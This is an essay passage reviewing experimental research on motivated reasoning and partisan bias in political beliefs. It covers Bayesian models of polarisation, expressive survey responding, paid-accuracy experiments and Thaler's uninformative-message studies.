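The effect is real, though modest. But in experiments like these, people usually already believe what they would like to be true. When a researcher reverses a study's conclusion so that it no longer fits the reader's wishes, it also stops fitting the reader's prior beliefs, whether the reasons for those beliefs were good or bad. Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected to the meta-analysis on these grounds, suggesting that the results could be a case of "beliefs affecting beliefs rather than desires affecting beliefs".

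### What a reasoner without wishes would do

A fair-minded person can take a study's result into account when rating its quality, as Jonathan Koehler argued in 1993. Suppose half of all studies on the death penalty are sound and half are careless. Sound studies reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, and careless ones do so 50% of the time. A new study finds that the death penalty deters murder. A reader who was already 80% sure of this should now put the chance that the study is sound at about 60%, while a reader who was only 20% sure should put it at about 34%, because a surprising result is more likely to come from careless work.

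The two readers rate the study's quality differently, but neither wants a particular answer, and both give the study the same weight as evidence. Both think it had a 70% chance of reporting deterrence if deterrence is real and a 30% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. The supporter's belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 90%, and the opponent's from 20% to 37%. A difference in quality ratings therefore does not show that people gave the evidence different weights, let alone that wanting a particular answer caused the difference.

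This example explains the ratings in the death penalty experiment, but not why the two sides moved apart. If a second study of the same kind found no deterrence, it would cancel the first, and both readers would return to their original beliefs. For beliefs to move in opposite directions, people need different background beliefs about how the evidence was produced. Alan Jern and colleagues worked out conditions under which this happens in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014).

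Two people can hear the same statement, both follow Bayes's rule, and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a senator says that a tax reform will benefit people like them. One listener thinks the senator would say this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so her confidence that it is true rises from 50% to 80%. The other thinks the senator works for people whose interests conflict with hers and mostly praises reforms that will harm her. She reverses the two figures, and her confidence falls from 50% to 20%.

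Something like this may occur in real debates about climate change. *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) discusses an experiment in which Republicans saw one of eight messages calling for more government action. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. The Republicans may have searched for counterarguments to an unwelcome message, or they may have inferred that the speaker was addressing people whose interests opposed their own, and that it made sense to do the opposite of what the message urged.

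People can diverge rationally, but this does not mean that every case of polarisation is rational. Druckman and McGrath acknowledge that accurate reasoning should not drive people apart if they receive the same information and interpret it in the same way. Anyone who explains a case of polarisation without appealing to motives therefore needs to say which background beliefs differ and, ideally, give evidence that people hold them.

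Party cues are easier to explain, because a voter who thinks her party usually has better policies should take its endorsement as a good sign. Little and Nunnari found that an endorsement from people's own party affected how they intended to vote on ballot propositions more than twice as much as a supporting argument did, which they note is compatible with rational inference.

People are also more likely to accept an argument as valid if they agree with its conclusion, even one as neutral as "Roses are living things". This habit can lead to mistakes that involve neither a wish nor a good inference. Williams grants that it could explain some of the errors people make with data about gun control.

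Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence for or against directional motives in beliefs about climate change. In one experiment, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but had no effect on knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have rejected the message because it contradicted what they wanted to believe, or because they already distrusted climate scientists. People who know more about the subject have had more opportunity to form a view of the scientists.

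The distinction affects what could change a person's mind. Someone who rejects a conclusion because she distrusts scientists may accept it if she hears the same information from someone she trusts. If she rejects it because of a motive, a new messenger will not be enough unless the messenger also makes the conclusion easier to accept.

People can also form inaccurate beliefs without a motive to do so. Druckman and McGrath cite a study in which a video promoting a climate conspiracy made both liberals and conservatives less likely to think that scientists agree about climate change. They also cite findings that people believe in climate change more on unusually warm days, whatever their politics. In both cases, people responded to what they saw but were poor judges of what counted as good evidence.

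### Distrust that comes from a wish

The table treats distrust and wishes as alternatives, but a wish can cause distrust. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models a person who has both an accuracy motive and a directional motive, and who settles on the conclusion that maximises

log(probability given the evidence) + value of holding the conclusion

Without the second term, this person picks the most probable conclusion. Adding a value to the logarithm of the probability is the same as multiplying the probability by a motive factor.

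Little's example is a newspaper report that a politician has abused her office. An unbiased reader of the report might assign these probabilities: 50% that the politician is corrupt and the newspaper fair, 35% that she is honest and the newspaper biased, 10% that she is corrupt and the newspaper biased, and 5% that she is honest and the newspaper fair. This reader's best guess is that the politician is corrupt and the newspaper fair. A second reader likes the politician and, because he wants her to be honest, doubles the weight of both possibilities in which she is. The combination of an honest politician and a biased newspaper now has a weight of 70, against 50 for a corrupt politician and a fair newspaper. He concludes that the newspaper is biased, although he has no feelings about newspapers.

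If a researcher asked this reader why he dismissed the report, he could sincerely reply that he doesn't trust the newspaper. A survey would show that his trust is low, and an analysis that controlled for trust would show no sign of a motive, because the motive would already have lowered his trust.

In the model, the two theories are also extremes on a scale. Levy's voters attach no value to any particular conclusion, while Kahan's attach a high value to whatever their group believes. Most people may lie in between, and the value may differ by topic. But researchers can't get the size of this value from the model, so they still need a way to measure it.

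### Looking at how people weigh evidence

Kahan agrees that many experiments fail to show motivated reasoning. In *Key Insight*, a page on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, he criticises studies that count people as biased because they did not change their minds. A person may accept that the new evidence is good, become a little less confident, and still hold the same opinion because her prior was strong. Or she may give the evidence a likelihood ratio of 1 because she has heard the argument many times and already taken it into account.

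Kahan proposes looking at the likelihood ratio instead. He argues that people who want accurate beliefs should weigh evidence by standards that do not depend on what they already think. Someone who based the ratio entirely on her prior would never change her mind, while someone who let her prior partly influence it would get closer to the truth, but slowly.

He separates this fault, which he calls confirmation bias, from politically motivated reasoning. In confirmation bias, a person's existing belief determines how much weight she gives new evidence, whereas in politically motivated reasoning, her group's position determines both the belief and the weight. The two look the same on an old issue such as gun control, where people have long held their group's view, but they should differ on a new issue. A person who has never heard of some technology has no existing belief about it, so if she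 weighs the evidence according to what suits her group, confirmation bias cannot be the reason.

This improves on asking whether people changed their minds, and it gives a good reason to study unfamiliar topics. It does less to answer Druckman and McGrath. A person with no opinion about a new technology may still have strong opinions about industry, government scientists and the politicians who favour it, so she could weigh the evidence along party lines because of whom she trusts. Even if a researcher measures how much weight she gives the evidence, that weight is the product b × m, which may be low because she distrusts the source or because she dislikes the conclusion. Some experiments, such as the one in *The Fake News Effect* (2020), avoid this problem by using messages that should not affect an unbiased reader's trust in the source.

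In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, Kahan himself warned that explaining beliefs by their usefulness becomes circular unless researchers also identify how the motive operates. Otherwise, a belief's usefulness is their only evidence that someone holds it because it is useful.

Ditto and colleagues defend their meta-analysis with an argument close to Kahan's. They excluded studies that measured only people's general opinions after reading the evidence, since priors should affect those. They required a rating of the information itself, such as the quality of a study's methods, and treat this rating as roughly equivalent to the likelihood ratio. The death penalty example shows the weakness in this, because the two readers gave the study the same likelihood ratio and still rated its quality differently.

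Ditto and colleagues also point out that psychologists routinely use the same design to show prejudice. If people give an essay a lower mark when they think a woman wrote it, nobody calls this rational. But a marker can do that because of a mistaken belief about women's writing, without wanting women to do badly. The comparison supports the claim that the judgements are biased, but leaves open whether a wish causes the bias. The same is true of a survey in which Ditto and colleagues described such results to 401 people online and asked whether the results showed bias. Ordinary people's opinions may help decide what should count as fair, but most people have no special knowledge of what caused the results.

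Ditto and colleagues make a stronger case for motivated reasoning when they cite individual laboratory studies. In some of these, researchers made sure that participants in different conditions had the same prior beliefs. In others, how much people belittled unwelcome information depended on how it made them feel, which is hard to explain by calm inference alone. The meta-analysis, which drew on existing studies, could not impose the same control. It establishes that partisans judge matched information differently, and the laboratory studies offer some reason to think that wishes contribute.

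### Williams's argument from the whole pattern

Another response is that researchers expect too much from a single experiment. Williams accepts that the usual experiments fit both theories. He also rejects the psychologist Keith Stanovich's defence that the prior beliefs people bring to such experiments are themselves products of motivated reasoning. Williams replies that they may be, but the experiments do not show where the beliefs came from. He proposes judging theories as scientists do elsewhere, by how simply they explain many findings and how well they fit with established results.

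In his own theory, Williams compares partisans to press secretaries. Press secretaries have to defend their employer, and they usually do it by selecting and framing facts rather than inventing them. Similarly, people who identify with a party want to promote its interests, and this unconsciously biases what they notice and believe. In support, Williams cites experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to argue for a conclusion. Their beliefs shifted towards it, even though they had no previous stake in it.

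This motive differs from the one in Mayraz's model, where people overestimate the chance of whatever would make them better off. Few people would be better off if crime were rising, yet supporters of a party that promises to fight crime may exaggerate it. A press secretary would want to believe in the crime wave because it helps the party's case. Williams considers this an advantage over theories in which people believe what comforts them. Little's formula can accommodate both motives because it uses the value of holding a conclusion rather than the value of its being true.

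Williams's theory also predicts that when facts are too clear to deny, partisans will disagree about how to interpret them. During the Iraq war, Democrats and Republicans came to agree on how many American soldiers had died and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. But they disagreed about whether that number was high or low, and about why there were no weapons. When the economy is so bad that everyone admits it, partisans disagree about who is to blame. And when they agree about how the stock market is doing, they disagree about whether it measures the health of the economy.

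Williams thinks that theories that leave out motives have trouble explaining several other findings. Partisans follow the news more when it suits their party. They rely on obviously biased media, although people who want to be accurate are usually careful about whom they believe. Sports fans and people in ethnic conflicts also interpret events in their own side's favour. He argues that a theory based on trust and information needs a separate explanation for each of these findings, whereas a motive to support one's side explains them all.

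A finding supports Williams's theory over a rival only if it is more probable under his theory than under the rival. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, examined a British survey that was under way when a video about the "Partygate" scandal unexpectedly came out. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Williams expects partisans to yield to clear evidence, because denying it would persuade nobody. But people who care only about accuracy would yield too. The result therefore counts against the idea that partisans ignore evidence altogether, but hardly helps to decide between Williams and his critics.

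The Iraq findings favour Williams more. Still, someone who sincerely thought the war necessary might regard a given number of deaths as low for what the war achieved, and might have trusted officials who said the weapons had been moved. The media habits are also less puzzling if partisans do not see the bias that is obvious to outsiders, or if they think the other side's media are worse.

Critics have a harder time dismissing the fact that the same pattern recurs in so many kinds of conflict. A football supporter's trust in certain newspapers cannot explain how he sees a foul that happens in front of him, though a critic could reply that he may expect more fouls from the opposing team. Each reply of this kind is plausible, but a critic needs many of them, and Williams is right that this makes the rival theory as a whole less probable.

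Williams admits that one finding fits his theory poorly. Partisans sometimes avoid hearing the other side's arguments, but a good advocate would want to know them to prepare an answer. He suggests that people may avoid opposing views to show loyalty, but adding another motive whenever the first one fails would make the theory harder to refute. It is also unclear how often ordinary voters act as advocates. Little and Nunnari, who varied the order in which people received information, found signs of motivated reasoning when participants had to argue for a side, but not when they only learned which party supported a proposal.

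Williams therefore gives good reasons to expect motives to affect political beliefs. His argument is weaker on how much they do so in a given case, since a voter who looks for arguments to defend a conclusion she favors on one issue may simply be relying on her friends on another.

### Changing the wish and leaving the information alone

A more direct approach is to change m while keeping a and b the same, so that any change in belief must come from the motive. Mayraz mentions a 1968 study which found that people at a racetrack were more confident in their horse after placing a bet than before. The bet gave them a stake in the horse's success but, as far as anyone knows, no new information about its chances. Mayraz also imagines parents whose child gets a place at one of two schools by lottery. The result is not evidence about which school is better, so if they begin to think more highly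 of the school their child will attend, it is probably because they want it to be good.

Party loyalty is harder to change because people cannot temporarily switch parties. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing*, Merola reports that most scholars now agree that researchers need to manipulate motives directly, but argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly.

Druckman and McGrath describe one of the few attempts to tell these explanations apart. Toby Bolsen and colleagues gave participants information about a 2007 American energy law. Some read that Democrats had endorsed it, some that Republicans had, and some read about no endorsement. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their position on the law, told others that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and told the rest neither. Participants who expected to justify their position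 judged the law by the information and ignored the endorsements. The others supported the law when their own party had endorsed it and opposed it when the other party had.

Two explanations could account for the instruction's effect. The endorsements may have worked through a directional motive, which the instruction replaced with an accuracy motive. Or people may have wanted to be accurate all along, and the instruction gave them a reason to make more effort. For example, a voter who normally saves time by following her party might read the details once she knows that someone will question her about them.

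Druckman and McGrath raise another problem. Telling participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation may have encouraged them to cheer for their party. If so, the instruction changed what they told the researchers but not their beliefs about the law.

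## Checking that people believe what they say

The four voters who ended up at 50% all believed what they said. A real respondent may know that the economy improved and still say that it got worse, because that answer lets her criticise the other party. Researchers call this expressive responding, which means giving a survey answer to show loyalty and not because one believes it.

In survey results, an insincere answer looks the same as a biased belief, but explaining it requires no theory of belief, because the respondent has not misjudged any evidence. Suppose 60% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's say that the economy got worse. If 10% of the first party's supporters say so only out of loyalty, half of the 20-point gap does not reflect a difference in belief. A researcher who studied how those people weigh economic reports would be trying to explain a belief they do not hold.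 It makes sense to check for insincere answers first, and doing so may take only a small payment or a well-chosen question.

### A question with the answer in plain sight

On Donald Trump's first full day as president in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever. Photographs showed that Barack Obama had drawn a much bigger crowd. For *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) surveyed 1,388 American adults over the next two days, showing them one photograph of each crowd.

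Half of the respondents had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41% got this wrong, compared with 8% of Hillary Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted. These mistakes could be sincere, since someone who had never seen the photographs might guess that the candidate he liked had drawn the bigger crowd. The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it. Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of nonvoters.

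The nonvoters' error rate shows roughly how many people answer such a question carelessly. Subtracting it leaves about 12% of Trump voters who apparently gave an answer they could see was false. *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* (Schaffner and Luks, 2018) presents this as evidence of expressive responding. When Robert Ross and Neil Levy later repeated the test, more Republicans than Democrats again chose the wrong photograph, though the effect was smaller (PsyPost, *Expressive responding*, 2024).

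The result shows that some people answer insincerely, but not how many do so on other topics. The share could be higher where the falsehood is less blatant, since someone who would never deny what is in a photograph might still exaggerate the unemployment rate. It could also be lower, because the White House was making an issue of the crowd that week, which gave Trump's supporters an unusually strong reason to take his side. The method is also hard to reuse, because few political questions have an answer that nobody could honestly get wrong.

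### Paying for correct answers

For less obvious questions, researchers can make insincerity expensive. Suppose that a respondent enjoys giving the answer that suits her party, and that this enjoyment is worth v to her. A correct answer earns her a payment of w. She thinks the answer that suits her party has a probability q of being correct, and that another answer has a higher probability p. If she cares only about the money and the enjoyment, she gives the answer she thinks more likely when

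w × (p − q) > v

If a survey pays $1 for a correct answer and a respondent values cheering for her side at 50 cents, she will answer honestly only when doing so raises her expected payment by more than 50 cents. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that unemployment fell and a 20% chance that it rose, saying that it fell earns her 60 cents more on average, so she gives that answer. If she puts the chances at 60% and 40%, it earns her only 20 cents more, so she keeps cheering and says that it rose. Payment should therefore work best on people who know the answer.

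Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, developed a model of this trade-off and tested it in two experiments. They ran the first in 2008 as part of a large election survey of volunteers, and the second in 2012 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Paying participants for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half.

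In the second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some participants for admitting that they did not know, which reduced the gap further. A simple example shows why it may have done so. Someone who has no idea which of five answers is correct has a 20% chance with each, so a $1 reward for a correct answer is worth 20 cents whichever she picks. If cheering for her party is worth 10 cents to her, she still picks its answer, for an expected total of 30 cents. But if "don't know" earns a guaranteed 33 cents, she will choose that. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

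That conclusion may go too far. A participant who sincerely thinks her party's answer is the most likely of the five, but gives it only a 30% chance, would also do better to take the 33 cents for "don't know". Paying for "don't know" therefore hides weak beliefs as well as insincere answers, and those beliefs can still be partisan.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, surveyed nationally representative samples of 618 Americans in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Respondents estimated economic figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A randomly chosen group earned $1 for each correct answer in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Everyone had to answer quickly, which made it harder to look things up.

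George W. Bush was president at the time, so understating economic problems generally favoured Republicans and overstating them favoured Democrats. Prior and colleagues defined partisan bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of a person's own party, minus the share that erred against it. The bias was 11.5 points without payment (39.6% minus 28.1%) and 6.1 points with payment (34.8% minus 28.7%). Payment therefore reduced the bias by 5.4 points, or almost half. The standard error of that reduction is 2.6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

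In 2008, a third group was not paid but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 3.4 points in this group, 3.8 in the paid group, and 9.9 in the group that got neither the money nor the message. If a request alone reduces bias about as much as paying $2 an answer, much of the bias cannot reflect firmly held beliefs.

However, the request raised the share of correct answers only from 33.2% to 33.5%. Mainly, people made fewer errors in favour of their own party and more errors against it. If they had simply been hiding what they knew, the request should have produced more correct answers. Some respondents may instead have distrusted their first guess and overcorrected, though differences this small could be due to chance.

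Prior and colleagues allow that a Democrat may know the unemployment rate and misreport it, or may not know it and reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. Later writers call the second congenial inference. It is quick, it suits her party, and she believes the result at least while she is answering. Some researchers count it as expressive responding, but a person who does this is not lying. Mentioning the president may encourage it. When the questions referred to Bush, payment and the request had only about half as much effect, although this difference could be due to chance.

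### Paying people to judge the news

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, used payment to study how people judge news headlines. Across four experiments, 3,364 Americans each rated 16 headlines, half of them true. Half of the true headlines and half of the false ones suited Democrats, and the rest suited Republicans. One false headline claimed that a White House chef had quit because Trump ate only fast food.

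In each experiment, some participants were offered $1 for judging at least 15 headlines correctly, or 50 cents for at least 13. Fact-checkers decided which answers were correct. Rathje and colleagues measured partisan bias as the number of headlines suiting a person's own side that the person rated as true, minus the number suiting the other side that they rated as true. In the first experiment, which had 462 participants, the offer reduced this bias by 31%, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31, and the average number of correct answers rose from 10.4 to 11.0. The offer affected people's answers even though most were some way short of earning anything. In the other three experiments, bias fell by 27% to 33%.

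The second experiment, with 998 participants, also tested a social reward. Some people could earn up to $1 by picking out headlines that members of their own party would like if they saw them on social media. They also judged whether each headline was true. The table gives the results, with accuracy measured as the number of true headlines a person rated as true minus the number of false ones rated as true.

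| What participants could earn money for | Accuracy | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| Judging accurately | 3.01 | 1.26 |
| Spotting what their party would like | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Both | 2.42 | not reported here |

Across the whole experiment, thinking about what their party would like made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although the group paid only to think about the party did not differ clearly from the unpaid group. It also made people more willing to share headlines that suited their side, whether true or false. But it had no measurable effect on partisan bias. If people had begun to believe whatever their party would like, they should have become more biased towards headlines that suited it. People may have become less accurate simply because the extra task distracted them.

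This is weak evidence against Kahan's theory, though. Participants were paid for predicting other people's reactions, not for believing a headline. Those who care about their party's approval may also have been thinking about that approval already.

The third experiment had 921 participants, matched to the national population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Half saw the headlines without the names of the outlets. Payment cut partisan bias by about a third whether or not people saw the names, so they were not relying only on the outlet's name when they favoured their own side. The fourth experiment, with 983 participants, tested a method that cost nothing. Some people read that most others value accuracy and that sharing false stories harms a person's reputation, and were told they would get their score at the end. They accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party. People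 who received neither the message nor the money accepted 35%, and those who could earn money accepted 49%.

When Rathje and colleagues combined the four experiments, they found that payment mostly made people more willing to accept true headlines from the other side. The share accepted rose from 37% to 52%. For false headlines that suited people's own side, the share barely changed, from 32% to 31%. If people had been endorsing those false headlines just to show support for their party, payment should have discouraged them. Many of them probably believed the headlines, or at least had no better guess.

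In the second experiment, 4.5% of participants who were not paid for accuracy said they had rated a headline by whether they liked it rather than whether they believed it. This figure is probably too low, because people who give insincere answers may not admit it. But the true figure would have to be much higher for insincere answers to explain most of the effect.

### How much insincerity there is elsewhere

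The early experiments on payment found larger effects than most later ones. In *Partisan Expressive Responding*, Graham (2026) reanalysed 44 American studies containing 242 questions. On average, Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by about 19% of the length of the answer scale. Payments, requests for honesty and similar measures reduced this gap to about 14%, a cut of roughly a quarter. Payment alone reduced the gap by about a third.

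These averages may understate insincerity, since a weak incentive won't stop everyone from cheering for their side. They may also overstate it, since incentives can change sincere answers. Graham found no sign that expressive responding was more common among strong partisans or more educated people, though we would expect it to be if people were cheering. Prior and colleagues had found that incentives mattered mainly to people who knew a lot about politics, so the evidence on who responds expressively is inconsistent.

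Results also vary by subject. Several experiments that tried to discourage insincere answers found very little insincerity among Republicans asked whether Obama is a Muslim, or among Democrats asked whether federal officials knew of the 9/11 attacks in advance. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Some people suspected it was true without fully accepting it. Those who confidently believed it tended to give the same answer later, which is unusual for false political beliefs. They were therefore probably not guessing, though a loyal supporter could also repeat an insincere answer.

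The newest experiment on the economy is directly relevant to the swing in consumer sentiment after the 2024 election. In April and May 2025, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that some participants could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Among participants who could not earn anything, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. Among those who could, the gap was 0.38, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

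The participants who could earn money spent longer on the questions and looked up more information, so they seem to have taken the offer seriously. The thoughts they wrote down before answering differed little from those of the other participants. Dolan quotes Graham's conclusion that the gap "appears to be mostly genuine". But predictions are hard to get exactly right, so a person who shifted her answer towards her party gave up only a small chance of winning $2. In another experiment, on expected inflation alone, incentives reduced the difference between the parties by about 70%.

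People's spending is a further check, because it costs them more than a survey answer does. Prior and colleagues cite work by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, who found that consumption rose after elections in areas with many supporters of the winner. Those supporters apparently meant what they said about the future. Their optimism need not have been biased, since they may have expected the winner's policies to work.

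### What payment cannot show

The voter could have several reasons for saying that the economy got worse, and payment would affect her answer differently depending on the reason.

| Why she says the economy got worse | Likely effect of payment on her answer |
|---|---|
| She knows that it improved and is cheering for her party | She says that it improved |
| She guessed from which party was in power | She thinks harder and may change her answer |
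| She does not believe the official figures | She gives the official figure and still does not believe it |
| Her friends and newspapers reported only bad news | None, unless she looks for other information |
| She wanted it to be true and has convinced herself | None, unless she reconsiders her reasons |

Only the first voter had been insincere. The second was saving effort, as bounded rationality predicts. In Lieder and Griffiths' terms, payment raises the value of a correct answer, so even a person with no stake in the matter should think longer. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments spent more time on each headline when they could earn money, about 16 seconds instead of 14. The experiments therefore show that people were not doing their best without payment, but not that a wish to favour their party was holding them back. Such a wish would, however, explain why the extra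 effort helped most with unwelcome truths.

The third voter is telling the researchers what they want to hear. Rathje and colleagues asked participants in three of the experiments whether they had answered against their beliefs to earn the money, and only 2.6% said yes. They also point out that the free method worked even though it gave people no financial reason to pretend. But those participants knew they would receive a score, so they still had some reason to think about what a fact-checker would say.

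A gap that remains when people are paid for correct answers is equally ambiguous. The fourth voter has different information and the fifth has reasoned from a motive, but both give the same answer whether or not a dollar is at stake. Even if the fifth voter built her belief on a year of one-sided reading, she sincerely expects it to earn her the dollar.

Some designs can help show whether payment reduces cheering or makes people think harder. Graham describes one in which researchers mention the payment only after people have read the question, so that people begin to form an answer in the usual way. This works only for the first question, because people then expect to be paid for the rest. In another, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar let respondents choose which information to consult before answering. Payment did not change their choices, which makes it more likely that payment changed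 what they were willing to say.

Some researchers doubt that sincerity matters much in politics. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for insincere answers "limited and ambiguous". They argue that people often use factual claims interchangeably to justify an allegiance that hardly changes. A voter who gives up one claim for $2 can find another, and she will vote the same way. This may be right about votes, but people can act like believers without believing, so a theory of how status changes beliefs has to be tested on people who hold them.

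### Reading a survey about biased beliefs

When a survey appears to show biased beliefs, the first thing to check is whether respondents had any reason to be accurate. A line asking them to be careful may be enough. If they could not say "don't know", many answers will be guesses, and guesses tend to follow party lines. If a question names a president, people may answer with their opinion of him. It also matters whether both sides accept the researchers' source for the correct answer, since someone who distrusts official statistics can give a sincere answer that the researchers count as an error.

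The 15% of Trump voters who chose the wrong photograph would mean little if 15% of nonvoters had done the same, so the error rate needs a comparison group. Asking the same people again some months later helps to separate settled beliefs from answers they made up on the spot. The date of the survey may matter too. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, note that researchers have rarely considered whether the meaning of such answers changes over time. An answer given in the week of an inauguration may express loyalty more than the same answer given a year later.

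## Ruling out differences in prior belief and trust

Even when a person sincerely believes her answer, a researcher sees only the product a × b × m and wants to know m, the part that comes from the wish. One way to find m is to send people a message that contains no information for them, which fixes b at 1. Another is to give everyone the same information but vary the order, because a wish can bias how someone reads an argument only if she already has the wish when she reads it.

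### A message with no information in it

The economist Michael Thaler sent uninformative messages to about 1,000 Americans in June 2018, in the main experiment of *The Fake News Effect*. In one question, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each participant gave her median guess, the figure she thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then randomly picked either True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which never did. The source, without being identified, told her that the answer was either greater or less than her guess. She then said how likely she thought it was that the message came from True News.

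Suppose a Republican guesses 56, giving a 50% chance that the rate is above that and a 50% chance that it is below. She then reads that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the rate were above 56, and Fake News would send it if the rate were below 56. The message is therefore equally probable from either source, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing about which source she got. The same is true if she reads that the answer is less. But if she wants crime to have risen under Obama, she may find "greater" easier to believe.

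Her opinions about crime, however extreme, cannot explain why she would rate the two messages differently, because each message refers to her own guess. Her trust in particular newspapers cannot explain it either, because the sources have no owners, history or politics. Common errors such as clinging to a prior or reacting too little to evidence would not make her favour one message over the other, because neither message contains evidence for her to misjudge.

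Participants rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. The standard error was 0.6, so the true gap probably lies between about 8 and 10 points. The estimate is based on 7,902 ratings by the 897 participants who preferred one party to the other, about 70% of whom preferred the Democrats. The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, which included refugees, gun laws, racial discrimination and climate change. It also grew with partisanship. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who likes both parties equally and about 14 for someone who gives one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

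A few questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, had no political content. Participants rated welcome political messages about 4 points higher than messages on these questions, and unwelcome ones about 5 points lower.

In terms of odds, welcome messages did about 1.6 times as well as unwelcome ones. If the motive helps welcome messages as much as it hurts unwelcome ones, the motive factor is about 1.25 for welcome messages and 1/1.25 for unwelcome ones. A bias of that size would only slightly reduce the effect of strong evidence on a voter. An unwelcome economist's report with a likelihood ratio of 4 would still move her from 50% to 76%, instead of 80%. But a weak unwelcome report, with a ratio of 1.2, would leave her slightly less convinced than before she read it.

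Participants also rated messages from Fake News 6 points more likely to be true than messages from True News. Someone who has guessed too high gets the message "greater" from Fake News and "less" from True News, so Fake News messages always point further away from the right answer. People who guessed wrong because of what they wanted to believe will welcome such messages. Participants did not trust Fake News more on the neutral questions, which suggests that wishes had already contributed to their errors about politics.

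The participants seem to have meant their ratings. Half of them could revise their guesses after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow it when it suited their party. Someone who only wanted to cheer for their party would have done so in the first guess and had no reason to revise it. Cheering also cost money, because each rating earned points towards a $10 bonus. Rating every message at 50% would have earned 75 points out of 100 each time, but participants averaged about 66. They treated uninformative messages as informative, although some of the lost points may come from overconfidence.

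Thaler preregistered the analysis and repeated the experiment in July 2019 with 1,050 new participants. The gap was 7.1 points on political questions that kept their original wording, but only 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Three of the original topics, including crime under Obama, no longer showed a clear effect. People's tendency to revise their guesses in their party's direction was also weaker and could be due to chance. The bias appeared again, but its size depends heavily on the question, and 9 points is probably a high estimate for political topics in general.

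### If the first guess is wrong

The reasoning fails if people's first guesses are not their true medians. Suppose the Republican writes 56 in a hurry but would say, if she thought about it, that there was a 54.5% chance the rate was higher. She should then put the chance that a message came from True News at 54.5% if it says "greater" and 45.5% if it says "less". That small error produces the entire 9-point gap without any motivated reasoning.

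This explanation requires supporters of both parties to understate their own side's view when they first guess. They might do so on purpose, because a participant who gives an absurdly high guess knows that the answer must be lower, so she can tell from the message which source she has drawn and score well on the rating. But nobody knew about the messages when answering the first question, and participants guessed no better on it than on later ones. They might also have reported a mean instead of a median, which would matter only if they thought a large error was more likely in one direction. But Thaler found much the same gap for guesses that lay exactly halfway between the participant's own upper and lower bounds.

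It is harder to rule out that the message makes people think again and that, because of what they usually read, they recall more facts that favour their party. Thaler replies that participants spent no longer on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) than on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). This reply is weak, because the times would also be equal if both kinds of message prompted the same second thoughts.

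Another problem is that the name "Fake News" could have reminded participants of media hostile to their side. A hostile source would rarely send a welcome message, so people who understood the name this way had a good reason to trust welcome messages, and the experiment would not have ruled out differences in trust. Such people should also have revised their guesses more after a welcome message than after an unwelcome one that they rated equally likely to be true. On average participants did not, though Thaler grants that the data are too imprecise to rule out that some people understood the name this way.

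The messages also differ from what people usually read outside an experiment. Little and Nunnari object that most real information does not come from a source with a known chance of being right, and does not tell people that the truth lies above or below their own guess. People's wishes may influence their beliefs most when a message is uninformative, because it gives them no evidence that limits what they can believe. Thaler expects precise information to bring the beliefs of motivated reasoners closer together.

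### News that is merely pleasant

People might trust messages that suit their party just because those messages are pleasant. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, also by Thaler, tests this with the same kind of message on subjects such as infant mortality, deaths in armed conflicts and the survival of children with leukaemia. More than 1,500 people took part, and some of the messages they rated concerned party politics or their own score in the experiment, so the effects can be compared.

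| What the welcome message favoured | How much more likely people thought it was to be true (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, 2018 | 9.1 | 7.9 to 10.3 |
| Own party, 2019, original wording | 7.1 | 4.7 to 9.5 |
| Own party, 2019, other questions | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Own party, good-news study | 5.3 | 3.7 to 6.9 |
| Own score, good-news study | 8.5 | 3.2 to 13.8 |
| A happier world, good-news study | −0.2 | −1.6 to 1.2 |

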